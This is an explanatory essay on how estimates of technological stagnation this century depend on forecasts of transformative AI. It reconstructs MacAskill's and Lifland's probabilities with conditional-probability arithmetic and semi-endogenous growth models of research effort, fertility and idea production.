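# How the probability of technological stagnation depends on whether transformative AI arrives

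## What stagnation and transformative AI mean in these forecasts

Technological stagnation is a long period in which growth in output or technology slows towards zero without a sudden catastrophe causing it. The philosopher William MacAskill put its probability this century at 35 percent in What We Owe The Future's *End Notes* (2022). The forecaster Eli Lifland gave 5 percent in his review of the book, *My take on What We Owe the Future* (2022).

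Lifland's and MacAskill's estimates of the probability of stagnation differ by a factor of seven, though Lifland accepts much of MacAskill's economic history. Much of the disagreement is about AI. Lifland thinks it far more likely than MacAskill does that AI will take over most human work before 2100, including the work of scientists and engineers, and he rules out stagnation if that happens. The probability of stagnation therefore depends heavily on a forecast about AI, because of what economists think makes rich countries grow.

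### Why growth depends on people looking for new ideas

An economy can produce more by adding equipment, but only up to a point. A bakery that buys a second oven may sell more bread, but a tenth oven will probably sit unused because nobody is free to work it. New ideas don't have this limit. If one factory adopts a better design for a solar panel, every other factory can use it too without leaving less for anyone else. Economists call such goods non-rival. A single discovery can raise the income of everyone who uses it, so how fast incomes rise depends on how many discoveries people make, which depends on how many people are looking. The Stanford economist Charles Jones, interviewed in *Baby Bust* (Gilson, 2022), calls people "the key input into producing ideas".

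Ideas, however, seem to be getting harder to find. Drawing on data from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, MacAskill estimates that American research effort, the total input to finding new ideas, rose about 22-fold between 1930 and 2020. Income per person in the leading economies kept growing at roughly 2 percent a year over that time, so each researcher was contributing much less to growth than before. Economists have built this pattern into semi-endogenous growth models, in which steady growth needs steadily growing research effort. These models are open to dispute. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), examined the main alternatives in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) and gave about a 75 percent probability to this kind of explanation for the steady growth of modern times.

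The extra research effort came from growth in both the population and the share of people doing research. The United States population grew about 2.5-fold over those ninety years, and by MacAskill's estimate the share doing research grew about ninefold. That share can never pass 100 percent and would presumably stop far short of it, so over the long run, growth in research effort has to come from population growth.

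Population growth is slowing, and populations may well shrink in the countries that do much of the world's research. A population stays constant when women have slightly more than two children each on average. *The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones 2022) cites 2019 United Nations figures that put the average at 1.8 in the United States, 1.7 in China and in high-income countries as a group, 1.4 in Japan and 1.3 in Italy and Spain. Immigration can make up the difference for one country, but not for the world. Because ideas cross borders, living standards anywhere depend on the combined population of all the countries that produce ideas.

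Jones uses a simple example to show why a shrinking population is so much worse for growth than a constant one. Suppose each person has one idea a year. A constant population of 1,000 adds 1,000 ideas every year. If the population instead shrinks by 1 percent a year, it adds 1,000 ideas, then 990, then about 980, and the total added never passes 100,000, so the stock of knowledge levels off. In the models Jones studies, living standards then level off too, whereas a constant population keeps getting richer without limit, though sometimes at an ever slower rate.

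In this account, people eventually stop getting richer, but this does not require a collapse. They keep what earlier generations discovered and end up richer than people are today. The research workforce may not shrink as soon as the population does, because the share of people doing research can rise for a while. Better education might also help, but Jones doubts that it could make up for having fewer people, since one very well-educated person cannot replace a billion people with an Einstein among them.

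Societies can build more computers and run more AI systems on the computers they already have. If those systems can find new ideas as well as people do, research effort will depend on how much a society invests in them, and it can keep growing while the population falls. Davidson points out that this would restore a feedback loop that operated for most of history, in which new ideas about farming or hygiene allowed more people to survive, and more people produced more ideas. The loop ended in richer countries around 1880, when families began to have fewer children even as they grew wealthier. With AI doing research, better ideas and greater wealth would lead to more AI systems, which would produce more ideas.

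The argument holds only if AI can do all, or nearly all, of research. If an essential step still requires a person, the number of people available to do it still limits progress. With that proviso, forecasting growth to 2100 requires forecasting AI too. Davidson calls the two tasks "closely entangled".

### Growth rates, doubling times and thresholds

Most of these forecasts concern gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. It equals world population multiplied by average income. The technological frontier is the country or countries with the most advanced technology and the highest income per person, and economists usually take the United States to represent it. Poorer countries can grow faster than the frontier for a time by adopting existing methods, which is called catch-up growth. GWP growth is therefore roughly the sum of income growth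 at the frontier, catch-up growth and population growth. The theory about researchers and ideas concerns growth at the frontier, but catch-up growth could keep GWP rising for decades after frontier growth slows.

Annual growth rates are easier to picture as doubling times. An economy growing at a constant annual rate g doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, where ln is the natural logarithm and g is a decimal (0.03 for 3 percent).

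| Annual growth | Years to double | Size after ten years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 2.6 | 13.8 |
| 3 percent | 23 | 1.34 |
| 1.4 percent | 50 | 1.15 |
| 0.5 percent | 139 | 1.05 |

The world economy has grown by about 3 percent a year since 1900, and it is growing at about that rate now. The International Monetary Fund expects 3.1 percent for 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). At that pace, the economy grows more than tenfold over an eighty-year lifetime. At 1.4 percent it triples, and at 0.5 percent it grows by about half, which a person could easily fail to notice.

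Davidson defines explosive growth as growth of more than 30 percent a year, about ten times the average pace since 1900. His plain-language companion piece, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), illustrates the speed with the electrification of factories and homes in Britain and the United States, which took from about 1880 to 1950 and would have taken seven years at ten times the pace.

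Growth close to zero was normal for most of human history, though it now sounds just as alien. Ten thousand years ago, on the estimates Davidson uses, the world economy took around 3,000 years to double, or about 0.02 percent growth a year. Those early figures are very uncertain, but hardly anyone doubts that growth was far slower than it is now. The steady 3 percent growth of recent generations is the exception, and it is weak evidence about the rest of this century.

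The forecasters do not agree on how slow growth must be to count as stagnation. MacAskill describes a world in which growth is somewhat slower than the 2 to 4 percent of the past hundred years, "tending towards stagnation", but gives no cut-off. Davidson puts it at the world economy doubling only about every fifty years by 2100, which is the 1.4 percent row of the table. For Jones, stagnation means that living standards stop rising altogether, which his model economies approach gradually but never quite reach.

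These are quite different events. A world growing at 1.4 percent a year would meet Davidson's threshold, but its economy would still triple in a lifetime, which is some way from the levelling-off Jones describes. It also matters whether a threshold refers to total output or to income per person. If population fell by half a percent a year while average income rose by 1 percent, GWP would grow at about 0.5 percent and take well over a century to double, but average income would double in seventy years. Forecasters should give looser thresholds higher probabilities, so a stagnation estimate means little unless it is stated with its threshold.

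### Two ways to define transformative AI

Transformative AI (TAI) is AI that can do most of the economically valuable work humans do, including research. Some forecasters write instead about artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that can do virtually any intellectual task as well as a person. The two ideas have much the same implications for growth.

Ajeya Cotra, who was Davidson's colleague at Open Philanthropy, instead defined TAI by its effects, as AI that drives GWP to grow by 20 to 30 percent a year. This is convenient for measuring how much AI matters, but it makes stagnation after TAI impossible by definition, which tells a forecaster nothing about the world. If TAI is defined by what AI can do, whether growth follows is an open question that requires argument and evidence. MacAskill comes close to treating the question as settled when he remarks in a note that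 "if we had AGI, we wouldn't be stagnating". He may well be right, but under a definition based on what AI can do, that is a claim about economics that needs support.

Under the definition by effects, an economy can also have neither stagnation nor transformative AI. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, simulated an economy in which AI gradually takes over more tasks. In the simulation, reported in *AI and explosive growth redux*, output was growing by 12 percent a year when AI had automated 40 percent of tasks. That economy has no transformative AI by Cotra's standard, but it is far from stagnation.

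An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date when AI reaches some defined level, including the chance that it never does. For example, Cotra's 2020 draft report gave about a 50 percent chance of TAI by 2050 and about 80 percent by 2100. The remaining 20 percent covers both later dates and the chance that TAI never arrives. These numbers are only an illustration, as Cotra has since moved her dates closer. The probability left over after a timeline's last date matters most for stagnation, though people quote it least often.

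### Conditional and overall probabilities

Suppose a commuter arrives late on 60 percent of the days when the railway cancels her usual train, and on 10 percent of the days when the train runs. These are conditional probabilities, because each applies to only one kind of day. Her overall chance of being late also depends on how often the railway cancels the train. If that happens one day in five, her overall chance is 0.2 × 60 percent plus 0.8 × 10 percent, or 20 percent.

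Now suppose a colleague on the same line accepts both conditional figures but believes that cancellations happen four days in five. He puts her chance of being late at 0.8 × 60 percent plus 0.2 × 10 percent, or 50 percent. Their estimates differ by 30 points only because they disagree about how often cancellations happen.

Stagnation forecasts divide possible futures into two branches. In the AI branch, AI replaces human researchers before the research workforce declines. In the No-AI branch it does not, though such a world could still have plenty of capable AI, as long as research depended on people. Each branch has its own conditional probability of stagnation, and the overall probability is the average of the two, weighted by how likely each branch is.

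The boundary between the branches depends on timing as well as technology. If research AI arrives in 2150, after the number of researchers has been falling for decades, the world is in the No-AI branch until then. The argument about fertility and ideas describes the No-AI branch, so a probability of stagnation based on that argument alone may be sound, but it applies only within that branch.

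## Splitting the stagnation estimate by whether AI arrives

The sum that gave the commuter's chance of being late also gives the overall stagnation probability. Write S for stagnation this century and A for the AI branch. Then:

P(S) = P(A) · P(S|A) + (1 − P(A)) · P(S|not A)

P(S) is the overall probability of stagnation, P(A) is the probability that AI arrives in time, and 1 − P(A) is the probability that it does not. P(S|A) is the probability of stagnation given that AI arrives in time (the AI branch), and P(S|not A) is the probability of stagnation given that it does not (the No-AI branch).

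The formula is an identity because every future belongs to exactly one of the two branches. It is a good way to check whether a forecaster's beliefs are consistent, though it doesn't show how likely stagnation is. Someone who gives one probability for stagnation and another for AI also limits, perhaps without noticing, the probabilities of stagnation they can consistently assign within the branches.

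MacAskill and Lifland both treat P(S|A) as zero, which removes the AI branch from the sum:

P(S) = (1 − P(A)) · P(S|not A)

The overall probability of stagnation now cannot exceed the chance that AI fails to arrive in time. A forecaster who is 80 percent sure of AI cannot consistently put stagnation above 20 percent, even if falling birth rates make them think stagnation is likely without AI. Dividing P(S) by 1 − P(A) gives the forecaster's probability of stagnation if AI does not arrive in time, even if they never stated one. Lifland used this division to work out what MacAskill's numbers imply.

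### MacAskill's four trajectories

MacAskill gives his numbers in endnote 2.22 of What We Owe The Future, where he sorts the possible paths of the world economy up to 2100 into four groups.

| Trajectory to 2100 | MacAskill's probability |
|---|---|
| Growth slows, tending towards stagnation | 35 percent |
| Growth becomes faster than exponential | 30 percent |
| Growth continues at 2 to 4 percent a year | 25 percent |
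| A global catastrophe kills billions of people | 10 percent |

He meant these as rough estimates. He thought each trajectory had a probability between 10 and 50 percent, warned of extraordinary uncertainty, and expected to disagree with several of his numbers by the time the book came out.

None of the four figures is the probability that transformative AI arrives, so readers have to infer MacAskill's P(A). He wrote only that faster growth would "perhaps" come from advances in AI. Later in the same note, he put the chance that misaligned AI systems take control of civilisation this century at around 3 percent.

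MacAskill's view of P(S|A) is clearer. In endnote 7.52, he says that a world with AGI would not be stagnating, which implies that P(S|A) is zero. He says this while explaining why stagnation would probably end at some point. Earlier in the book, he argued that AGI could allow a society to fix its values permanently. A stagnating society would not have AGI, so its culture would keep changing, and over thousands of years a culture that restarted growth would emerge.

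Endnote 7.49 covers forecasts of when AGI will arrive. MacAskill looked at several forecasting methods and concluded that they all made early arrival at least plausible, with "perhaps" a 10 percent chance by 2036 and a 50 percent chance by 2050. He then stressed that AGI's arrival this century was far from near-certain. In a report separate from his work on growth, Davidson put the probability of AGI by 2100 at between 5 and 35 percent, with a central estimate of about 20 percent. Cotra could see herself settling on a probability anywhere from about 60 to about 90 percent for TAI by 2100. In surveys of AI experts, the average forecast gave at least a 25 percent chance that AGI was more than a hundred years away. Depending on which forecast is used, the probability of the No-AI branch could be anywhere from about 10 to 95 percent.

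### Lifland's reconstruction

In *My take on What We Owe the Future*, Lifland complained that MacAskill had left readers to work out such an important number. He assumed that almost all of MacAskill's 30 percent for faster growth came from TAI. Adding the 3 percent for AI takeover gave a 33 percent chance of TAI by 2100 and a 67 percent chance of no TAI. MacAskill's 35 percent for stagnation has to fall entirely within that 67 percent, so on this reading he gave stagnation a probability of 35/67, or about 52 percent, if TAI doesn't arrive by 2100.

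Lifland estimated an 80 percent chance of TAI by 2100, though he could imagine settling anywhere between 60 and 90 percent after further thought. His 5 percent chance of stagnation has to fall within the 20 percent chance that TAI doesn't arrive by then, so he gave stagnation a 25 percent chance if TAI doesn't arrive.

| | MacAskill, as Lifland reads him | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| TAI by 2100 | 33 percent | 80 percent |
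| Stagnation if there is no TAI | 52 percent | 25 percent |
| Stagnation overall | 35 percent | 5 percent |

The two men therefore disagree about both how likely worlds without TAI are and what would happen in them. Lifland expected a country facing stagnation to turn to human cloning or genetic enhancement to produce more talented researchers. He thought taboos were the main obstacle to both, and that the chance of becoming a world power would be a strong reason to break them.

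Lifland also doubted that research had become as unproductive as MacAskill believed. Both accept that research effort has grown at least 500-fold since 1800. Because productivity has grown no faster than before, MacAskill infers that each unit of effort now achieves less than a five-hundredth of what it once did. Lifland suspected that the statistics miss much of what the internet has added, and that recent research has not yet had time to affect GDP. He found it plausible that the true rate of productivity growth had risen 5- to 50-fold. Taken literally, this is hard to accept, since five times the usual 2 percent would be 10 percent a year, and fifty times would mean that productivity doubles every year. MacAskill had already argued that older statistics left out at least as much, including most of the value of the telephone, electric light and running water. Lifland was not persuaded,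 because he thought the internet mattered far more to researchers than the telephone had, but he said he was particularly unsure about the delay before research affects GDP.

Other forecasters gave estimates close to Lifland's. He belongs to Samotsvety, a forecasting group that, by his account, invites people mainly for their past scores and the quality of their comments. Five members, including Lifland, gave a combined forecast of 5 percent for stagnation this century, with a range of 1 to 10 percent. The group also published an 81 percent chance of TAI by 2100, barring an earlier catastrophe. Those figures imply a 5/19, or about 26 percent, chance of stagnation without TAI. This estimate is not independent of Lifland's 25 percent, because he was one of the five and the group had discussed AI risk together. Still, even the top of the group's range for stagnation this century, 10 percent,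 is far below MacAskill's 35 percent.

Lifland was 95 percent confident that MacAskill's 35 percent for stagnation was too high, 85 percent confident that the 33 percent for TAI was too low, and 75 percent confident that the 52 percent for stagnation without TAI was too high. Each confidence level is his estimate of the chance that a large group of sensible forecasters and experts, with a thousand years to think over today's evidence, would end up on his side of MacAskill's number. It makes sense that he was most confident about the overall stagnation figure, since a mistake in either of the other two could be enough to make it too high.

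### Swapping the timelines

Swapping the two forecasters' AI timelines while keeping their other beliefs fixed shows how much of the sevenfold gap comes from AI. If MacAskill keeps his 52 percent chance of stagnation without TAI but adopts Lifland's 20 percent chance that TAI doesn't arrive, his overall stagnation probability falls to about 10 percent. If Lifland keeps his 25 percent but adopts MacAskill's 67 percent chance that TAI doesn't arrive, his rises to about 17 percent.

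| | 67 percent chance of no TAI (MacAskill) | 20 percent chance of no TAI (Lifland) |
|---|---|---|
| 52 percent stagnation without TAI (MacAskill) | 35 percent | 10 percent |
| 25 percent stagnation without TAI (Lifland) | 17 percent | 5 percent |

Replacing only MacAskill's timeline with Lifland's lowers his stagnation estimate by about 25 percentage points, while replacing only his view of worlds without TAI lowers it by about 18. MacAskill's chance of no TAI is 3.35 times Lifland's, and his probability of stagnation without TAI is about 2.1 times Lifland's. Multiplied together, these ratios give the sevenfold gap between their overall estimates. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplying becomes adding, the difference in timelines accounts for about 62 percent of that gap.

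Lifland gave stagnation roughly a tenth of the weight that MacAskill did, partly because he expected it to last about 600 years if it came, while MacAskill expected more than a thousand. Lifland wrote in a footnote that timelines were doing "about half of the work" in explaining this gap. A factor of 3.35 is about half of a factor of ten in multiplicative terms, because it leaves a factor of about three for everything else.

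The swap assumes that a forecaster could change his mind about AI without changing his mind about worlds that lack it, which is doubtful. Someone who gives TAI an 80 percent chance would need a special explanation for a century without it, unlike someone who gives it only 33 percent. Perhaps governments had banned it or technology had stalled in general, and such worlds may be especially prone to stagnation. If MacAskill adopted Lifland's timeline, he might therefore reasonably raise his 52 percent estimate, and his overall figure would then fall less.

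AI that falls short of AGI could push the estimate the other way. Ferenc Huszár, in a comment under Lifland's review, objected that the discussion left out such AI. His examples included AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and so makes biologists more productive without replacing them. A world full of such tools could still belong to the No-AI branch. Someone optimistic about AI should expect good tools even if AI never replaces researchers, and so should give stagnation a lower probability in that branch. It is not obvious which effect is larger, so the 10 and 17 percent are rough guides.

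### How well the reconstruction holds up

Lifland inferred the 33 percent, and faster growth is not the same event as the arrival of AGI. Some of MacAskill's 30 percent for faster growth could come from other technologies, which would make his probability for AI lower. His probability for AI could also be higher, because AGI might arrive on one of his other trajectories. AGI could come too late in the century to change the overall pattern, regulation could hold growth at 2 to 4 percent a year, or a catastrophe could follow AGI's arrival.

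The extra 3 percent for AI takeover is a smaller problem. MacAskill's four trajectories already add up to 100 percent, so takeover must fall within one of them. Lifland's sum is right if takeover is counted among the catastrophes. If it is part of faster growth, he has counted it twice, so the probability of TAI goes back to 30 percent and the probability of stagnation without TAI becomes 35/70, or 50 percent.

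Catastrophes affect the estimate more. Lifland's 80 percent for TAI assumes that no catastrophe happens first, but the 67 percent he assigns to MacAskill's worlds without TAI includes futures in which billions of people die. Those futures are neither stagnating in the relevant sense nor growing normally. Excluding them leaves 35 percent for stagnation and 25 percent for continued growth, so stagnation's share is 35/60, or 58 percent. This figure fits the theory about researchers and ideas better than 52 percent does, because the theory concerns growth that no catastrophe interrupts.

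The correction makes MacAskill look more pessimistic, but it barely changes the result of exchanging the two forecasters' timelines. If Lifland also allowed 10 percent for catastrophe, his 20 percent for worlds without TAI would shrink to 18, and his conditional stagnation probability would rise from 25 to about 28 percent. Exchanging the timelines would again give about 10 and 17 percent, because the correction changes both forecasters' numbers in much the same way.

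The dates in endnote 7.49 are harder to reconcile with Lifland's reading. If MacAskill did give AGI even odds by 2050, and AGI rules out stagnation, then the entire 35 percent for stagnation must come from cases where AGI has not arrived by 2050. Stagnation would need a probability of at least 70 percent in those cases, and more if AGI might also arrive between 2050 and 2100. The next table shows how likely stagnation must be in the No-AI branch to give an overall probability of 35 or 5 percent at different chances of AI, assuming that stagnation never happens in the AI branch.

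| Chance that AI arrives in time | Needed in the No-AI branch for 35 percent overall | Needed in the No-AI branch for 5 percent overall |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 44 percent | 6 percent |
| 33 percent | 52 percent | 7 percent |
| 50 percent | 70 percent | 10 percent |
| 65 percent | 100 percent | 14 percent |
| 80 percent | impossible | 25 percent |

If the probability of AGI is 20 percent, Davidson's central estimate, MacAskill's figure requires stagnation in fewer than half of the cases where AGI doesn't arrive, which is a fairly modest claim. If the probability is above 65 percent, MacAskill's figure is too high, however pessimistic one is about birth rates. Most of Cotra's range is above 65 percent, so accepting her view of AI usually means rejecting MacAskill's estimate of stagnation.

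Even odds of AGI by 2050 would also be hard to reconcile with the probabilities MacAskill gives his other trajectories. He gives faster growth only 30 percent, so at least another 20 percentage points of AGI would have to come from the 35 he gives to continued growth and catastrophe together. AGI would then often arrive without speeding up growth. That is possible, but it is hard to square with his confidence that a world with AGI could not be stagnating. He also said that several methods made the 2050 date plausible, then gave reasons to doubt it. Lifland's one-third is probably closer to what MacAskill believed in 2022.

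The choice affects the result of the swap. If MacAskill's numbers were 50 percent for AI and 70 percent for stagnation without it, adopting Lifland's timeline would lower his stagnation estimate to 14 percent, and adopting Lifland's view of worlds without AI would lower it to 12.5 percent. The disagreement about those worlds would then explain slightly more of the gap than the disagreement about AI timelines. The two would explain equal shares if MacAskill's chance of AI were about 47 percent. Below that, timelines explain more, and Lifland's 33 percent is well below it.

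Both forecasters also assume that P(S|A) is exactly zero, and Lifland's estimate depends on this much more. If stagnation had a 5 percent chance even after AI took over research, MacAskill would have to add less than 2 points to his 35 percent, while Lifland would have to add 4 points to his 5 percent, nearly doubling it. The more confident someone is that AI will arrive, the more their estimate of stagnation depends on P(S|A).

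### MacAskill's reply and his later view

MacAskill commented under the review on 6 September 2022, five days after it appeared. He praised Lifland for stating his disagreements so clearly and apologised for being too busy to engage fully. He did not give his probability for AI or say whether he accepted the 33 percent.

The two sets of estimates may also have been made differently. Lifland tried to account for what other informed people believed. After talking to people who had read his draft, he concluded that MacAskill's figures were closer to a personal impression, with little adjustment for other people's opinions. Adjusting for them might have narrowed the gap, since many of the people who had studied AI timelines most closely expected TAI sooner than MacAskill did.

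By 2025 he expected it much sooner. "I've really changed my view on AI timelines," he said in an interview recorded that February with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. He now took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years. He had previously put more weight on the steadiness of progress over the past century, which suggested that the future would probably look similar. Since 2017 he had informally compared this approach with one based on the mechanics of particular trends. He thought the second approach had done better on the early spread of the coronavirus, solar power and AI. He acknowledged that superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting contests, did not share many of his new views.

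A month later, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), he and Fin Moorhouse wrote that there was "a serious chance" of AI far smarter than humans within a decade. They thought an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly accelerates progress in AI and other technology, was more likely than not this century. They also argued for a claim close to one MacAskill had made in passing in endnote 7.52. Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while they estimated that AI systems' research effort would grow at least 25-fold a year if current trends continued. Once AI did as much research as people, total effort would therefore grow far faster than it does now, and they expected this to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said he expected AI's share of the economy to keep growing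 until AI had automated essentially all of it.

MacAskill does not seem to have become more optimistic about a world without AI. In the 2025 interview, he said that without it he did not expect the next hundred years of technological progress to be as impressive as the last hundred. This is a weaker claim than predicting stagnation, but it is consistent with his book. If he kept his 52 percent for stagnation without TAI and raised his probability of TAI to just over one half, his overall probability of stagnation would fall to about 26 percent. With Lifland's 80 percent for TAI, it would be about 10 percent. MacAskill's 35 percent therefore depends on a view of AI that he no longer holds, and people who quote it as his current opinion are probably overstating how likely he thinks stagnation is.

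MacAskill thought AI could arrive later than he expected if some steps in research needed people for a long time, or if countries held AI back without a formal agreement. He found the second possibility more convincing, and one of his examples was human cloning, which has long been feasible but which countries have chosen not to pursue. Lifland had used cloning to argue the opposite, that a country threatened with stagnation would abandon the taboo. MacAskill also thought that pressure to go ahead with AI would build until it was hard to resist. But if shared taboos are as durable as his example suggests, they could block both AI researchers and the main alternatives to them. Both the No-AI branch and stagnation within it would then be more likely.

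## Growth if AI never replaces human researchers

The 52 and 25 percent chances of stagnation without TAI are rough judgements, but much of the reasoning behind them fits into one equation. It comes from the semi-endogenous growth models and links growth to the effort people put into research:

g = θ · S^λ · A^(−β)

A is the level of technology and g is its growth rate. S is research effort, which in the No-AI branch has to come from people. The other three symbols are constants. θ is the overall productivity of research. λ allows for crowding. When it equals 1, doubling research effort doubles growth, and when it is lower, some of the extra researchers duplicate each other's work. β measures how much harder ideas get to find as technology improves. If β is 0, they never get harder to find. If it is 2, doubling the level of technology cuts the growth from a given amount of research to a quarter.

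Growth stays steady only if S^λ rises exactly as fast as A^β. The growth rate of S^λ is λ times that of S, and the growth rate of A^β is β times g. Setting the two equal gives:

g = λ · (growth rate of S) / β

With λ = 1 and β = 2, research effort that grows by 4 percent a year supports 2 percent growth indefinitely. If effort grows by only 1 percent a year, growth gradually falls to 0.5 percent, and if effort stops growing, growth falls towards zero. Because θ does not appear in this second equation, a single improvement, such as better-run laboratories or helpful AI tools, can speed growth up for a time but does not change the rate at which it finally settles.

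### How much harder ideas are getting to find

The main evidence on β comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), who compared research effort with results across industries, products and firms in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They found effort rising and research productivity falling everywhere they looked. For example, it takes more than 18 times as many researchers to keep doubling the density of computer chips at the usual pace as it did in the early 1970s. They also found that research productivity in the American economy as a whole had fallen 41-fold since the 1930s.

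Such data can be used to estimate β, because the steady-growth equation implies that β equals λ times the growth rate of research effort divided by the growth rate of technology. Bloom and his co-authors measured technology by total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and equipment. Research effort grew about three times as fast as productivity, so β is about 3 if λ is 1. Each doubling of technology then takes about eight times as much research effort as the one before.

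The notes to What We Owe The Future give a lower β, about 2. Leopold Aschenbrenner calculated it for MacAskill using income per person instead of total factor productivity, because better technology also makes it worthwhile to install more equipment, which raises incomes but not total factor productivity. Between 1950 and 2014, American income per person rose about 3.7-fold, or 2 percent a year, while research effort rose about 12-fold, or 4 percent a year. Dividing 4 by 2 gives the β of 2, so each doubling of income per person takes four times the research effort. MacAskill warned that this β may be too low, because some of the rise in incomes came from one-off gains unrelated to technology. He added that it could also be too high, because the data concentrate on formal research and may overstate how fast total effort grew.

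*Should-Read*, a short commentary from the Washington research organisation Equitable Growth, questioned the benchmark used by Bloom and his co-authors. They treat an idea as a fixed percentage improvement, and it is not obvious why each researcher should be expected to deliver the same percentage in a rich economy as in a poor one. The objection makes less difference than it might appear to, because the gain per unit of effort also fell in absolute terms. On Aschenbrenner's figures, it fell by about two-thirds, as the absolute yearly gain in income rose about 3.7-fold while effort rose 12-fold. Stagnation is also a matter of percentage growth, however an idea is defined.

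Lifland raised a different doubt in *My take on What We Owe the Future*. He accepted that returns diminish within an established line of research, but pointed out that a new paradigm brings a new supply of easy discoveries, as recent work on language models did. Science often does work this way. However, the economy-wide data cover more than eighty years, including the arrival of computers and molecular biology, so the estimates of β already average over such shifts. Future shifts would have to be larger or more frequent than past ones for returns to diminish more slowly than those estimates imply.

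### A worked example

Suppose that β is 2, λ is 1, growth is now 2 percent, and the research workforce stops growing today. Set today's technology at 1. Growth is then 0.02/A², and the yearly increase in A is growth times A, or 0.02/A. This means that A² rises by 0.04 every year, because the rate of increase of A² is 2A times the rate of increase of A. So after t years:

A² = 1 + 0.04t

After 75 years, A² is 4 and technology is at twice today's level. Growth is 0.02/4, or 0.5 percent.

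Now suppose that the workforce shrinks by 1 percent a year. The yearly increase in A² starts at 0.04 and shrinks along with the workforce, so it is 0.04 × e^(−0.01t). Adding up these increases gives:

A² = 1 + 4 × (1 − e^(−0.01t))

After 75 years, e^(−0.75) is about 0.47, so A² is about 3.11 and technology is at 1.76 times today's level. Growth is 0.02 × 0.47/3.11, or about 0.3 percent a year. The exponential term shrinks toward zero and A² approaches 5, so technology never exceeds √5, or about 2.24, times today's level.

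| Years from now | Growth, constant workforce | Technology, constant workforce | Growth, shrinking workforce | Technology, shrinking workforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 percent | 1.00 | 2.0 percent | 1.00 |
| 25 | 1.0 percent | 1.41 | 0.83 percent | 1.37 |
| 50 | 0.67 percent | 1.73 | 0.47 percent | 1.60 |
| 75 | 0.50 percent | 2.00 | 0.30 percent | 1.76 |
| 100 | 0.40 percent | 2.24 | 0.21 percent | 1.88 |
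| 200 | 0.22 percent | 3.00 | 0.06 percent | 2.11 |

With a shrinking research workforce, technology approaches a ceiling that a constant workforce would reach in a century and then pass. Over 75 years, though, the two paths are similar. Most of the slowdown occurs because ideas get harder to find and research effort no longer rises to compensate. Even if the workforce kept growing by 1 percent a year, growth would fall to about 0.8 percent after 75 years.

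How soon this counts as stagnation depends on the threshold. With a constant population and no catch-up growth, growth in the example falls below Davidson's 1.4 percent after 11 years, 0.5 percent after 75 years, and 0.1 percent after 475 years. If the population shrinks along with the workforce, total output starts to fall after about 18 years, although each person's income is still rising. All these periods start when research effort stops growing, which may not happen soon.

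Whether β is 2 or 3 matters little here. Both estimates are based on research effort growing by about 4 percent a year. If effort then stops growing, growth falls to a quarter of its starting rate in 75 years with either value. With a β of 2, income growth falls from 2 to 0.5 percent, and with a β of 3, productivity growth falls from about 1.3 to 0.33 percent.

### Jones's Empty Planet

Jones replaces research effort with population in the same equation. In his simplest models, everyone has ideas while doing ordinary work, so the number of people finding ideas falls with the population. Living standards rise towards a ceiling while the population gradually vanishes, an outcome he calls the Empty Planet. His baseline contains no AI researchers, so it describes only the No-AI branch.

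Jones starts from 1 percent productivity growth and a population shrinking by 1 percent a year. Living standards then level off 60 to 90 percent above today's, depending on λ and β. This ceiling is lower than the one in the worked example mainly because growth starts at half the rate. With β at 0, the ceiling is about 170 percent above today's level. Jones also says technology takes 85 to 133 years to get halfway to its ceiling when β is above 0, but his formula yields those figures for a population shrinking by half a percent a year. For a population shrinking by 1 percent a year, it yields roughly 50 to 75 years.

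Jones thinks a shrinking population is unlikely to end up with more machines and buildings per person, which could keep incomes rising without new ideas. Equipment wears out at 3 to 5 percent a year or more, much faster than populations shrink, so owners would replace less of it. He also assumes that knowledge is never lost. If it decayed at a steady rate, living standards would eventually fall instead of levelling off. Tasmania's technology did decline over thousands of years after rising seas cut its small population off from the rest of Australia, but Jones expects modern storage to preserve knowledge better.

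Jones then lets families choose how many children to have. Parents bear the costs of raising a child but ignore the benefit of the child's ideas to everyone else, so they have fewer children than would be best for society. A government could correct this by subsidising children. If it acts early enough, population and income both grow without limit, an outcome Jones calls the Expanding Cosmos. If it waits too long, the stock of knowledge becomes so large compared with the population that one more child's ideas add almost nothing, and even the best policy then leads to the Empty Planet.

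In Jones's main example, the opportunity disappears when productivity growth falls below 0.1 percent a year. If growth starts at 2 percent and the population shrinks by half a percent a year, that takes about 260 years under his equations, so governments are unlikely to miss the opportunity this century. His good outcome, the Expanding Cosmos, is more relevant to forecasts for 2100. In it, the population grows by 1.16 percent a year, but income per person grows by only 0.43 percent and takes about 160 years to double. Jones explains that growth over the past century also drew on temporary sources, such as rising education levels. Even a successful fertility policy would therefore leave average incomes rising far more slowly than people are used to.

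Jones says that his results are "not a forecast", and he names AI first among the developments that could prove them wrong. He writes that "automation and artificial intelligence could enhance our ability to produce ideas sufficiently" for living standards to keep growing while the population falls. In his interview with Gilson, he again listed advances in AI among the unknowns, along with longer lives, and said the slowdown was "not right around the corner". He does not give a probability for any of these possibilities.

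### From the model to a probability

The equation produces a single growth path for each set of inputs, so a probability of stagnation has to come from uncertainty about the inputs and about whether the equation is right.

Fertility is the most visible source of uncertainty. Jones notes that families have no reason to settle at the replacement level of about two children, and forecasters disagree about whether the world's population will fall before 2100. Whether it falls determines whether Jones's kind of stagnation occurs, in which living standards stop rising altogether. It matters less for looser definitions of stagnation, because growth slows far below today's rate in every case in the worked example. After 75 years, growth is about 0.8 percent if the workforce grows by 1 percent, 0.5 percent if it stays constant and 0.3 percent if it shrinks by 1 percent.

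The research workforce can also grow for a while without population growth. The United States spent 3.1 percent of its GDP on research and development in 2019, by a measure that probably leaves out much of what firms spend on innovation. A society could spend several times as much. With a β of 2, quadrupling research effort would support one more doubling of technology at the usual pace, or about 35 years of growth at 2 percent.

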